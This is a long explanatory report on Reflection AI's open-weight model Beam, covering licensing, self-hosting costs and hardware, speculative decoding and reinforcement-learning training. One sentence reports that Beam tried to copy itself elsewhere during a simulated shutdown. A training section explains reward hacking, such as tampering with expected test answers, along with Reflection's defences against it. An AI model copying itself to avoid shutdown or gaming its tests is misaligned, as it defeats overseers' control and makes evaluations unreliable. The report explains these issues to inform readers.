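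Meta would lose much more, because its label and revenue threshold depend on its ability to stop people who ignore them. It could fall back on contract law. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced the licence on a CD-ROM of telephone listings against a buyer who had put the listings online, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect them. But the court also said that a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, so Meta could sue a hosting firm that had accepted its terms but might have no claim against one that got the weights from somebody else. Even a claim against a firm that had accepted the terms could fail, because federal copyright law overrides some contract claims. Another appeals court rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius against Google for that reason in 2022.

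The firm with $30 million in revenue would be unwise to build a business on these doubts, because it would have to tell investors and customers that its main product depended on winning a lawsuit against Meta. A licence can therefore affect what companies do even if a court would not enforce it. This also gives Beam's permissive terms practical value, because nobody has to pay a lawyer to find out whether they need permission.

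### Is Beam open source?

Apache 2.0 is an open-source licence by any common standard. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has approved it. But people normally call software open source because they can get its source code, the form in which programmers write and change it. A model has no exact equivalent. The weights are similar in one sense, because developers can change Beam by fine-tuning them. But to change what Beam originally learned, they would need the training data and code.

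The Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for open source AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to publish the data itself, but the description must list any data that is public or available from third parties and say where to get it. The definition takes no position on whether copyright covers weights, and allows that they may turn out to be free without any licence.

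Beam meets the requirement for weights but fails the one for code, because Reflection released code for running and fine-tuning the model but not for the full training run. That alone disqualifies Beam as open source, even if the description of the data in Reflection's technical report is judged sufficient. By this definition, Beam is an open-weight model under an open-source licence, and the headlines that call it open source are wrong. Muse Spark Open also fails on the licence, because the Initiative does not accept terms that restrict who may sell a work. Meta itself calls that model "open-weight".

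Not everyone accepts the definition. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends free-software licences, objected that a system cannot be open source if its developer withholds the data, a stricter test that Beam would also fail. Meta, by contrast, argued that no single definition fits AI, after the Initiative had said that Meta's earlier Llama models did not qualify.

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude models whose licences require a separate commercial licence for particular uses, which would appear to rule out Muse Spark Open. Beam's Apache 2.0 licence has no such requirement, and the exemption does not depend on publishing the training code. The licence could therefore satisfy the European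 rule even though Beam is not open source by the Initiative's definition. Developers of exempt models must still publish a summary of the training content.

An Apache licence doesn't guarantee the release of training data or code, so a buyer can learn more from a list of components than from any single label. The European Open Source AI Index's *Reka Flash* entry covers Reka Flash 3.1, which has the same licence as Beam. It lists published weights for the finished model, but no training data, training code or weights from before the final stage of training. Reflection has released much more around its model, including the harness and the fine-tuning recipes, but it has not released the training data or full training code either.

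## Running Beam on a company's own servers

A business that wants to run Beam itself has to copy the weights to a server with enough memory, start a serving engine there and connect it to the programs its staff use. Engineers call this self-hosting, whether the business owns or rents the server. Beam's largest version is about a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second. Arranging the server is harder than downloading the weights, because even the smallest version needs at least two of Nvidia's current data-centre GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing).

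### BF16, FP8 and NVFP4

EconoTimes lists the formats of Beam's weights as BF16, FP8 and NVFP4. All three store a number roughly as scientific notation does, with one bit for the sign, a few bits (the exponent) for the rough size, and the rest (the fraction) for the digits.

BF16 stores each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Rounding a number to BF16 changes it by at most about 0.4%. Developers commonly train models in this format, and a company that wants to fine-tune Beam would normally start from the BF16 weights.

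FP8 stores each number in eight bits. The variant that developers usually choose for weights has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, so the rounding error can reach about 6%. The largest number it can store is 448, so each group of weights shares a multiplier, called a scale factor, that brings the group into range.

NVFP4, a format Nvidia designed for its recent GPUs, stores each weight in four bits, which can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Every block of 16 weights shares an eight-bit scale factor, and each matrix of weights has its own scale factor too. If the largest weight in a block is 0.12, the block's scale factor is 0.02, because 6 × 0.02 = 0.12. A weight of 0.045 in that block is 2.25 times the scale factor, which rounds to 2, so the model calculates with 0.04 instead. A weight of 0.004 rounds to zero.

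Errors of this size do limited harm because the model adds up thousands of products at each step, and many of the errors cancel. The small blocks also help, because one unusually large weight spoils the precision of only 15 others. Some quality is still lost. Deutscher mentions this trade-off for Beam's smaller versions but gives no figures.

Nvidia evidently considers the loss acceptable in its own models. vLLM's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B BF16*, a setup guide for one of Nvidia's small models, treats the NVFP4 version as the default and the BF16 version as a reference. For the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia (2026) directs users with less hardware to the NVFP4 version. But Nvidia used NVFP4 while training Nemotron 3 Ultra, so the weights could adapt to the rounding. A model converted only after training may lose more. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in NVFP4 because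 it sells the chips that run the format best.

A company should therefore compare the formats on its own tasks, especially if it plans to use Beam as an agent. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to finish a job, and any mistake ruins the job. If each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, the agent finishes about 61% of its jobs. At 99%, it finishes about 37%. A short question-and-answer test could easily miss that difference of half a percentage point.

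A company that fine-tunes the BF16 version also has to convert the result itself if it wants a smaller format. Tools such as Nvidia's Model Optimizer can do this, and Nvidia used it to make an NVFP4 version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model it had not developed. But converting a large model takes a lot of memory. In *MiMo-V2.5 (New model)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user reported spending much of a day trying and failing to convert a 310-billion-parameter model on their own hardware.

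### How much memory Beam needs

Beam's 501.3 billion parameters take up about 1,003 GB in BF16, which uses two bytes for each. FP8 halves this to about 501 GB, plus a little for scale factors. NVFP4 uses four bits per weight plus an eight-bit scale factor for every 16 weights, which averages 4.5 bits per weight, or about 282 GB. An estimate in the same forum thread, 174 GB for the 310-billion-parameter model, also works out at 4.5 bits per weight.

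The NVFP4 files will probably be somewhat larger than 282 GB, because developers often keep the most sensitive parts of a model in a more precise format. Nvidia (2026), for example, uses NVFP4 for most but not all of the main weight matrices in Nemotron 3 Ultra. If 5% of Beam's weights stayed in BF16, the total would rise to about 318 GB.

Nvidia's standard data-centre servers have eight GPUs. The table below shows roughly how much GPU memory each type of server would have left after loading Beam, based on each GPU's nominal memory.

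| Server | Total GPU memory | Left with BF16 | Left with FP8 | Left with NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100 | 640 GB | Does not fit | 140 GB | 360 GB |
| Eight H200 | 1,128 GB | 125 GB | 630 GB | 850 GB |
| Eight B200 | 1,440 GB | 440 GB | 940 GB | 1,160 GB |
| Eight B300 | About 2,100 GB | 1,100 GB | 1,600 GB | 1,820 GB |

FP8 on eight H200s is a reasonable starting point. Another vLLM setup guide, *DeepSeek R1*, uses the same server and format by default for a model with 671 billion parameters, a third more than Beam. The H100 and H200 can also hold the NVFP4 version, but they have no circuits for four-bit arithmetic, so they must convert the weights to a larger format before calculating. NVFP4 therefore saves memory on these chips without providing its full speed gain.

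Two B200s would have about 80 GB left after loading the NVFP4 version, enough to serve a small team. A company could also connect two DGX Stations, Nvidia computers that sit beside a desk and have one large GPU each. Nvidia's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) explains how to run Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on such a pair. Each GPU has roughly 250 GB of memory, so two could hold Beam in NVFP4. Nvidia's racks of 72 GPUs have around 20 TB, enough for about twenty copies in BF16.

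Keeping the experts in the server's ordinary memory and fetching them when a token needs them would be slow, even though each token uses only 23.4 billion parameters. An H200 reads its own memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, while the usual connection to ordinary memory carries about 64 gigabytes per second, 75 times less. Fetching 23.4 GB of FP8 weights over that connection would take more than a third of a second per token. The weights that every token uses could stay on the GPU, but the experts in use change constantly.

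The idea fails when the server has many users. If each token used a random 5% of the experts, 100 tokens from different users would together need more than 99% of them, so the server would have to fetch almost the whole model at every step.

#### The cache for long contexts

The GPUs also need memory for the text that Beam is working on. For each token it has read, a language model keeps intermediate results, called keys and values, so that it does not have to process the whole text again before writing the next token. In a standard design, the size of this cache in bytes is:

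2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. The heads are parallel parts of the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. A hypothetical model with 60 layers and eight key-value heads of size 128, storing its cache in BF16, would need about 246 kilobytes per token. A document of 100,000 tokens would need about 25 GB. A full context of one million tokens would need about 246 GB, nearly as much as all of Beam's weights in NVFP4.

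The memory Beam needs for its cache depends on its design, and many recent models have ways of shrinking the cache. Storing the cache in FP8 would halve its size. But each user needs a separate cache, except for any text they share, such as a common set of instructions. In the hypothetical model, ten programmers with 100,000 tokens each would need about 250 GB. This is twice what eight H200s have left after loading Beam in BF16, but loading Beam in FP8 would leave more than enough room.

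A company can also set a lower context limit than the model allows. According to Interfaze's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B BF16*, Nvidia's small model accepts up to a million tokens, but the limit falls to 256,000 on a single H100. The weights alone take up about 60 GB of that GPU's 80 GB.

### What a serving engine does

A serving engine receives requests, divides the work among the GPUs and sends back the answers. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. The vLLM guide for DeepSeek R1 gives a single command to start the model, with options that show some of the choices an operator has to make. One option splits each weight matrix across eight GPUs, another places whole experts on different GPUs, and a third specifies the format of the model's tool calls. Reflection's ready-made configurations should settle most of these choices for Beam.

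The engine also greatly reduces the cost per token by combining requests from many users. To write one token for one user, the GPUs read about 23 GB of Beam's FP8 weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the calculation. With 100 users, they read nearly all 501 GB at each step but produce 100 tokens, so each token needs only about 5 GB of reading. With 1,000 users, it needs about 0.5 GB. A hosting company with thousands of customers therefore gets many more tokens from a GPU than a company with thirty programmers, even with the same software.

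Better software can raise output considerably on the same hardware. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's optimisation system, Maxwell, tuned DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to reach three times vLLM's peak output on B200s. With more than a hundred simultaneous sessions, each user got answers twice as fast. These are doubleAI's results for its own product on a different model, so Beam might gain less.

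### Speculative decoding

A model normally generates one token per pass through its weights. A GPU spends much of each pass waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so it could often check several tokens in about the time it takes to generate one. In speculative decoding, a small drafter model, like the one in Beam's release, predicts the large model's next few tokens, and the large model checks them together.

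Each round has four steps:

1. The drafter proposes the next few tokens, say four.
2. Beam processes all four in a single pass and calculates how probable it would have made each one, given the tokens before it.
3. The engine goes through the proposals in order, accepting or rejecting each one.
4. At the first rejection, the engine discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement token. If it accepts all four, it adds a fifth from Beam's own probabilities, which the same pass has already calculated.

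The rule for accepting tokens prevents the drafter from influencing what Beam writes. If the drafter gives a token probability q and Beam gives it probability p, the engine accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection, the engine picks a replacement from the tokens that Beam gives a higher probability than the drafter does, with each token's chance proportional to the difference.

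Suppose the next word can only be "yes" or "no". Beam gives each a probability of 50%, but the drafter gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%. The engine accepts five-sevenths of the drafter's "yes" proposals, so "yes" appears 50% of the time. It replaces the rejected proposals, 20% of the total, with "no". It also accepts every "no" the drafter proposes, which is another 30% of the total, so "no" appears 50% of the time. The results match Beam's probabilities exactly. A poor drafter therefore makes Beam slower but does not make its answers worse.

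Overall, the engine accepted 80% of the proposals in this example. If a is the chance that it accepts each proposal and k is the number of tokens in the draft, a round always produces at least one token. It produces a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on. The average number of tokens per round is therefore:

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this gives about 3.4 tokens per round. Drafting eight tokens instead of four raises the average only to about 4.3, because the engine often rejects a token before the end of the draft. The drafter's quality matters more. At a = 0.6, a four-token draft yields only 2.3 tokens per round.

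The gain in speed is smaller, because drafting takes time too. If drafting each token takes 5% as long as a Beam pass, a round with four drafted tokens takes 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, and Beam runs about 2.8 times as fast instead of 3.4. Beam's mixture-of-experts design can reduce the gain further. When Beam serves a single user, five tokens use more experts than one does, so the GPUs have to read more weights. With many users, the GPUs read almost all the experts anyway, and the extra tokens add little time until the GPUs run out of computing capacity. At that point, checking tokens that the engine rejects takes capacity away from other users.

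Some drafters, such as DFlash and its later version DFlash2, draft a whole block of tokens at once. The vLLM guide for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning lists DFlash as an option. The drafter starts with a row of blank positions and fills them all in a single pass, using the large model's internal activity on the text so far. A long draft therefore takes hardly more time than a short one. But the drafter chooses each token without taking into account its choices for the other positions, so later guesses tend to be worse. The formula above, which assumes the same acceptance rate throughout, would overstate the yield of a long block.

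Speculative decoding may speed Beam up less after a company fine-tunes it. Reflection's drafter imitates the original Beam, so its predictions will match the modified model's output less often. This doesn't make the answers wrong, but the company may have to retrain the drafter to recover the speed.

### When self-hosting costs less

A hosted service charges for each token, while a server costs the same each month however much the company uses it. The break-even point is therefore the server's monthly cost divided by the hosted price per token. If a server cost $40,000 a month and the hosted service charged $2 per million tokens, the hosted service would be cheaper for a company that used fewer than 20 billion tokens a month.

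Reflection had not set a price for Beam at its release, and partners such as Baseten set their own, according to Marshall. The nearest comparison is Meta's Muse Spark Open, which four providers offered at $1.25 per million input tokens (those the model reads) and $4.25 per million output tokens (those it writes). A company that sends three input tokens per output token would pay an average of $2 per million tokens. Coding agents often read far more than they write. At nine input tokens per output token, the average falls to $1.55 and the break-even point rises to about 26 billion tokens.

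Beam may well be cheaper to host than Meta's model. Marshall calculates that each Muse Spark Open token takes about 1.8 times as much computation as a Beam token. If prices followed computation exactly, Beam would cost about $1.11 per million tokens on average, and a company would need to process 36 billion tokens a month to justify the $40,000 server. Beam's low computing needs help anyone who runs it, so they are not a specific reason to self-host.

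Twenty billion tokens a month is about 7,700 tokens a second if Beam runs around the clock. If staff use it only during office hours, eight hours a day for 22 days a month, the same volume requires nearly 32,000 tokens a second during those hours. Whether one server can handle that depends on the GPUs, the software and the ratio of input to output tokens, since a server processes input much faster than it generates output.

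Idle time makes each token more expensive. Suppose the $40,000 server can process 15,000 tokens a second when fully busy.

| Share of capacity used | Tokens per month | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38.9 billion | $1.03 |
| 50% | 19.4 billion | $2.06 |
| 25% | 9.7 billion | $4.12 |
| 10% | 3.9 billion | $10.29 |

The server costs half as much per token as the $2 service when fully used, but twice as much at 25% use, which is about the most that office hours allow. Speeding up the software with tuning like doubleAI's saves money only if it lets a company use fewer servers, because each server costs the same however quickly it finishes the work. A company can also lower its cost per token by giving an idle server work that is not urgent, such as checking old code overnight, or by renting by the hour and switching the server off in the evening.

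The $40,000 also leaves out the cost of engineers and a backup server. Two engineers at $15,000 a month each would raise the break-even point from 20 to 35 billion tokens. A company that cannot tolerate interruptions needs a second server, which would raise it further, to 55 billion. Small users would find it hard to recover these costs, while a large company can spread them over many projects and may already employ the engineers.

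A company that buys a server also risks hosted prices falling while it is still paying for the hardware. vLLM (2026) describes early tests of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, in which each GPU processed 7.8 times as many tokens as a GB200-generation GPU on a test of agent work, at the same speed for each user. Nvidia helped write the post, and the figure comes from one favourable comparison. But even a much smaller improvement would let hosting companies with new hardware cut their prices. A company that rents by the month could also move to the new hardware.

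On price alone, then, self-hosting suits companies with heavy and steady demand. Most others would need a different reason.

### Reasons other than price

Reflection AI tells enterprises that they can customise and run its models on their own infrastructure or through its partners, without "vendor lock-in". A customer can avoid much of the lock-in without owning a server, because any hosting company may offer Beam and the customer can switch hosts while keeping the same model. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) makes a similar case for open weights, arguing that organisations can use cheaper models for ordinary work and keep the most powerful ones for the hardest problems. Organisations can also do this with hosted models, including those that Microsoft sells through its cloud.

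Control over data is a stronger reason. With a hosted service, prompts and documents pass through another company's machines. A contract can forbid the host to keep or read them, which is enough for many businesses. But an organisation that is not allowed to send its data outside, or that works on a network without an internet connection, has to run a model on its own hardware, even if it costs several times as much per token. It is then responsible for protecting the data, including the logs of everything its staff have typed, which may be more sensitive than any single document.

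Self-hosting also lets a company decide when its model changes. A bank that has spent months testing one version of Beam for a regulated process can keep that version for years. A hosting company may withdraw a version that few customers use, or change how it runs the model while keeping the name. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) shows that such differences are common. The firm tested 103 hosted services for six open-weight models, not including Beam, on tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. It compared each service with a copy it ran itself, and 24 scored significantly lower than the firm's copy. Only two or three would be expected to do so by chance. The firm says providers quantize weights, limit the length of answers and sometimes introduce bugs.

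This result gives only limited support to self-hosting. Most of the services did not score measurably lower, and a customer can use the index to choose among them. However, the margin of error averaged 4.3 points, so the index would miss small losses. More importantly, Artificial Analysis is expert at running models. A company new to this work could introduce bugs and would have no published index to reveal them. It could compare its server's answers with those of Reflection's reference implementation, but it would have to repeat the comparison after every change.

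Customisation is a good reason for some companies to run Beam on their own servers, though it takes more hardware than running the model. A common method of full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the training software stores several numbers for every weight. For Beam that is about 8 TB, or at least four servers with eight B300s each. Most companies would instead train a small set of additional weights and leave the original ones unchanged, which needs far less memory. They could also rent the hardware for a few days and then run the customised model on a smaller server.

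Baseten, which hosts models for other companies, warns that running an open model can require "serious GPU hardware". It has an obvious interest in saying so, but Beam's memory requirements support the claim. Staff may be harder to find than the hardware. Serving engines change quickly. For example, vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* contains 584 changes from 270 contributors. A company can skip some updates, but it would miss security fixes and support for new hardware. If it installs them, it has to check that Beam still works as before.

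Attackers can also use the engine to get into the company's network. Researchers found several serious flaws in vLLM in 2025, at least one of which could let an attacker run code on the server. The vLLM guide for DeepSeek R1 includes an option that lets the engine run code downloaded with the model. This is sometimes necessary, but a careful operator would read that code first and keep a fixed copy of it. The operator also has to limit what Beam can reach, because it tried to copy itself elsewhere in Reflection's simulated shutdown. If a hosting company runs Beam, it secures the servers, but the customer still has to restrict any access Beam has to the customer's internal systems.

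Before buying hardware, a company can use a hosted version of Beam, or a rented server if its data is confidential, and count the tokens it uses over a few months. If its use is heavy and steady enough, it can then buy servers and run the same weights on them.

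## How Beam was trained to solve tasks in fewer tokens

The number of tokens Beam writes affects the cost of a task wherever the model runs. Reflection tried to reduce that number in training by lowering Beam's reward when it used more tokens than it needed. This method helps only if a model can already solve a good share of its tasks, so the outcome also depended on what Beam had already learned and on the quality of the tasks.

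### Pretraining

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Reflection completed this stage in under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the 23.8 trillion training tokens were about 35% English web pages, 35% code and 24% science and mathematics, with most of the remainder in other languages. Only 13.7 trillion were unique. Reflection repeated the material it valued most, so the average piece of code appeared 2.3 times in the training data.

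Developers usually clean web pages with simple rules based on features such as document and word length. These rules suit ordinary prose but throw out a lot of technical writing. Reflection first sorted pages by subject, then filtered each subject separately. It calculated that the usual rules would have removed 80% to 88% of its web text on mathematics, code and science, or about 1.8 trillion tokens.

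Testing every change on the full model would have taken too much computation, so Reflection used a series of smaller models with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It estimated the "compute efficiency" of each change, which was 1.2 if the old recipe would have needed 1.2 times as much computation to predict text equally well. Reflection treated differences of less than 5% as noise. It also gave the smaller models proportionally less text, so that they repeated it as often as Beam would, because a source that helped the first time a model trained on it might have helped less by the third. The full model then performed about as well as Reflection had predicted from the smaller ones.

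During pretraining, a mixture-of-experts model can send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little. Reflection adjusted the routing throughout pretraining to prevent this. By the end, the busiest expert in a layer handled on average 1.04 times an equal share of the tokens.

Reflection pretrained Beam on passages of 16,384 tokens, then extended its context to a million tokens in a second stage, midtraining, using material with answers that Reflection could check. Beam's design reduces the memory such long contexts need. Five out of six layers attend only to the last 512 tokens, so only eight or nine of the 52 layers have to keep keys and values for the whole text. By the cache formula given earlier, the cache takes roughly 35 kilobytes per token in BF16, about a seventh of what the hypothetical model needed. A full million-token context would take about 35 GB.

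### Rollouts and sandboxes

Reinforcement learning followed a round of learning from examples. It trained Beam's coding teacher, not the released model, though press accounts call both Beam.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In a coding task, Beam receives a description of the problem and a copy of the software. It reads files, runs commands and edits the code through its harness, Mirror CLI, then submits its solution. A program called a verifier tests the solution and sets the reward. The research firm SemiAnalysis explains that developers run several rollouts of the same task, sometimes hundreds. The training software can then compare the rollouts and make the model more likely to repeat the choices made in the better ones.

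Each attempt runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a mistaken command cannot damage anything outside. Sandboxes are hard to run in large numbers because they take time to start, their number fluctuates as attempts end, and a model may unexpectedly use up all of a sandbox's resources, as SemiAnalysis points out.

| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 GPUs | 6,144 | About 10,500 |
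| Duration | Under four weeks | Four weeks |
| GPU time | At most 4.1 million hours | About 7.1 million hours |
| Amount of training | 23.8 trillion tokens | Over 100 million rollouts |

Reinforcement learning therefore took at least 1.7 times as much GPU time as pretraining. By contrast, DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model had taken about 2.7 million GPU-hours for pretraining and only 5,000 for post-training.

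Reflection ran a hundred million rollouts in four weeks, or about 41 a second. It had 110,000 running at once, so if that number held throughout, the average rollout lasted around 45 minutes. Each one used about four minutes of a single GPU's time, including weight updates. Rollouts could run to 256,000 tokens, according to *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (Park, 2026), a Korean developer forum's summary of Reflection's announcement. That limit is probably the source of the lower figure one early report gave for Beam's context window.

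Marshall puts the number of sandboxes at about 1.3 billion, including those used for evaluations and experiments. At peak, they ran on 883,006 virtual CPUs, which are shares of ordinary processors that cloud companies rent out, across 23 clusters on Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, which is also a launch partner. The total comes to about thirteen sandboxes for every rollout, but the main run accounts for only some of them, and a single coding attempt could need two because Reflection graded the solution in a separate sandbox.

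Reflection made many of the coding tasks from real changes to software. The verifier had to fail the code from before the change and pass the code with the change applied. Reflection made other tasks by removing a feature from a working program and asking the model to restore it. For command-line tasks, a script containing the reference solution had to earn the full reward in all five trials, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero in all five.

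### When training and inference software disagree

Large reinforcement learning systems usually separate training from generating rollouts. *RLAX* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Apple in which a central trainer periodically publishes new weights, and inference workers fetch them and generate rollouts. In an asynchronous system, the trainer and workers do not wait for each other. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on computers contributed by volunteers around the world. Reflection's system was also fully asynchronous, and updating the workers' weights took 12 seconds.

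The workers need software that generates text quickly, while the trainer needs software that can calculate how to change the weights. The two programs may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, even though they run the same model. For example, a worker might pick a token that its software gives a probability of 50%, while the trainer's software calculates 49% from the same text and weights.

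This matters because many training methods scale each token's effect by the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.98. The ratio is meant to correct for changes in the model since the attempt, but here the model has not changed, so the correction introduces an error. A single 2% error does no harm, but an attempt can contain 20,000 tokens. If every ratio were too low by just 0.1%, multiplying them together would give about two billionths instead of 1, and the attempt would count for almost nothing. Real errors partly cancel, and many methods avoid multiplying over a whole attempt, but longer attempts still require the two probabilities to agree more closely.

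Beam's expert routing is another source of trouble. In each of 49 layers, the router picks 8 of 256 experts for every token, which makes nearly eight million picks in a 20,000-token rollout. When two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can lead the trainer to pick a different expert from the one used in the rollout. The trainer then adjusts an expert that had no part in generating that token. This produces no error message, but the model learns more slowly, or improves for a while and then gets worse.

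Deutscher reports that Reflection worked particularly hard to avoid such mismatches. Long rollouts cause a related problem even when the software matches perfectly, because a 45-minute attempt can begin with one version of the weights and end with another.

Reflection also automated its response to certain errors in the training data. Training software regularly saves a copy of the model and the state of the run. When the system finds such an error, it goes back to an earlier copy and continues from there, so Reflection would lose only the work done since that copy. The system presumably has to skip or repair the faulty data, or the error would recur.

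Reflection says these measures left its clusters with practically no downtime, but downtime doesn't include time spent repeating lost work. Goodput, the share of time that goes into lasting progress, is a better measure of efficiency. It reached 92.3% towards the end of pretraining, equivalent to leaving about 470 of the 6,144 GPUs idle. While training steadily, the GPUs averaged 21% of their theoretical maximum speed. Meta reported about 40% for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, but that model was not a mixture of experts, a design that spends more time moving data between chips.

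### How a penalty on tokens can go wrong

Reflection wanted Beam to solve tasks without wasting tokens, so it added a penalty for using too many. Antonoglou told Marshall that the penalty is hard to get right. If developers apply it naively, he said, the model "will just learn to not solve the task", because writing little is easier than doing the work.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and every thousand tokens subtracts 0.03. A 20,000-token attempt then has a penalty of 0.6. If it succeeds half the time, its average reward is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Giving up at once scores 0, so the model does better by not trying. If the penalty applies only to successful attempts, the same attempt scores 0.4 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.2.

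| What the model does (invented example) | Every attempt pays | Only successes pay |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up at once | 0 | 0 |
| Uses 20,000 tokens, succeeds 50% of the time | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Uses 20,000 tokens, succeeds 80% of the time | +0.20 | +0.32 |
| Uses 10,000 tokens, succeeds 50% of the time | +0.20 | +0.35 |

Comparing attempts at the same task does not solve the problem. Suppose four attempts at a hard task all fail, after 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 tokens. If the token penalty applies to every attempt, their rewards are −0.3, −0.6, −0.9 and −1.2. The first is above the average of −0.75, so training makes the model more likely to fail quickly. If the penalty applies only to successful attempts, all four get a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

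The second rule is also flawed, because it gives a negative reward to any success that takes more than about 33,000 tokens, so the model would score higher by failing. With rollouts of up to 256,000 tokens, Reflection would have needed a much smaller penalty, a cap, or a penalty that depended on the task.

In *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot AI's Kimi Team described a length penalty that adapts to the task by comparing several answers to the same question. The shortest answer gains 0.5 if it is correct, the longest loses 0.5, and the others fall in between. A wrong answer can lose points for being long but cannot gain any for being short, so giving up quickly earns no bonus. The team trained the model without the penalty at first, because the penalty could slow early learning. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), Arora and Zanette reduced the reward only for correct answers,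 based on how long each was compared with other correct answers to the same problem.

### What kept Beam from giving up

Antonoglou attributed Beam's use of fewer tokens to the amount of training. He said that with enough reinforcement learning, a model learns to solve the task and be brief at the same time.

Practice can help. In the invented example, trying becomes the better choice once the model succeeds more than 60% of the time. More rollouts also give the model more chances to find a short solution, which then stands out from the rest. But a model that has already learned to give up gets no practice at solving tasks, and more training with the same reward would only make it give up more reliably. Something else must have kept Beam trying while its success rate was low, such as a better form of penalty or a delay in applying it.

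The choice of tasks probably helped too. Under a token penalty, a model does best on an impossible task by giving up immediately, so a model that meets many such tasks gets a lot of practice at giving up. Reflection discarded terminal tasks that a strong model had failed to solve within a set number of attempts, and rejected coding tasks whose descriptions left out something the tests required. Reflection presents this as general quality control, but it would also have reduced the risk that a token penalty would teach Beam to give up.

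A penalty on tokens also makes cheating more attractive. In the invented example, an honest solution of 20,000 tokens earns 0.4. A model that changed the expected answers in the test might need only 2,000 tokens and would earn 0.94. Developers call this reward hacking, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes several defences against it. Reflection graded coding solutions in a separate sandbox, so Beam could not tamper with the tests from its own. Another model inspected the solutions that passed, and any it judged to be hacks earned nothing. Reflection also had an agent try to cheat on each terminal task and discarded the tasks where it succeeded. Some early terminal tasks ran the agent and the verifier in the same environment, until Reflection found this too easy to exploit.

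### Does brevity cost nothing?

When Marshall asked what Beam had given up for its shorter answers, Antonoglou replied: "You don't give up anything."

There are good reasons to doubt this as a general rule. Models that reason at length before answering have made large gains, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists longer chains of reasoning among the ways to improve performance by using more computation. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* shows accuracy and answer length rising together as Kimi k1.5 trained. That doesn't prove that longer answers caused the higher accuracy, but Arora and Zanette's results also suggest that length helps. Their penalty greatly reduced the computation needed to run models, but it also slightly reduced their accuracy.

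Beam has a setting for reasoning effort, which Park describes as a trade-off between answer length and performance. If Beam does better when it writes more, a user who wants shorter answers gives up some performance.

Antonoglou could still be right in a narrower sense. A model may read the same file three times, or check a result it has already confirmed. A penalty that removed only this kind of waste would make Beam cheaper to run at every effort setting without making it worse. To find out whether that happened, Reflection would have to train the model twice in the same way, with and without the penalty, and compare the scores. Early indications from Artificial Analysis are that Beam uses few tokens for its level of ability, but they compare it with other companies' models, so they don't show whether the penalty removed only waste.

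Even that comparison might not reveal a loss on the hardest tasks. Suppose a test has 90 easy tasks, which both copies always solve, and 10 hard ones. If the penalty lowered the success rate on the hard tasks from 50% to 30%, the overall score would fall only from 95% to 93%. A company that bought Beam for the hard tasks would see the full 20-point drop.

According to Antonoglou, making the penalty work took a very large amount of reinforcement learning. Beam's scores were still rising with more computation when the run ended, so Reflection might have used some of that computation to train Beam to solve more tasks instead. Using the penalty may well have been sensible, because shorter answers save money every time someone runs the model.

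### Skills that Reflection did not set out to teach

Reflection says that Beam became better at browsing the web even though its training included no browsing tasks. According to Constantin, the company also says that once Beam had web access, it started asking other AI models questions and using text-recognition tools to read documents, both by itself.

Beam cannot process images, so it needs another program to turn a scanned page into text. Pretraining on code and technical writing would have taught it that such programs exist, and terminal tasks gave it practice in using unfamiliar ones. Training didn't need to reward text recognition specifically, as long as it led to right answers.

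The claim about browsing is harder to assess. The *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise says that Beam developed web browsing "organically", but its chapter on training the coding and agent teacher has a section on web search, alongside those on software engineering and mathematics. This suggests that Beam practised finding information online. Both can be true if the search tasks used a simple search tool and "browsing" means moving around websites, or if Reflection noticed the improvement before it added search tasks.

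Beam scored 77.4 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, slightly above Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. This is evidence of the skill, but not of how Beam acquired it. Browsing scores from several points in the training run, with a list of the tasks Beam had practised by each point, would be much better evidence of that.

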